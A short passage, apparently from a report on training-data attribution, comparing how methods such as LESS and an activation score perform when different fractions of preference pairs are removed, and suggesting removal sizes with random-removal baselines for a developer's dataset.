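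The fraction removed can change which method looks best, as the preference experiment shows most clearly. LESS did better than the activation score when 3,000 pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were. The failures on assistant habits persisted at both 10% and 25%, so the fraction removed does not explain them. For the developer's 100,000 pairs, it would be sensible to try several sizes, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, each with several training runs and a random removal of the same size for comparison.
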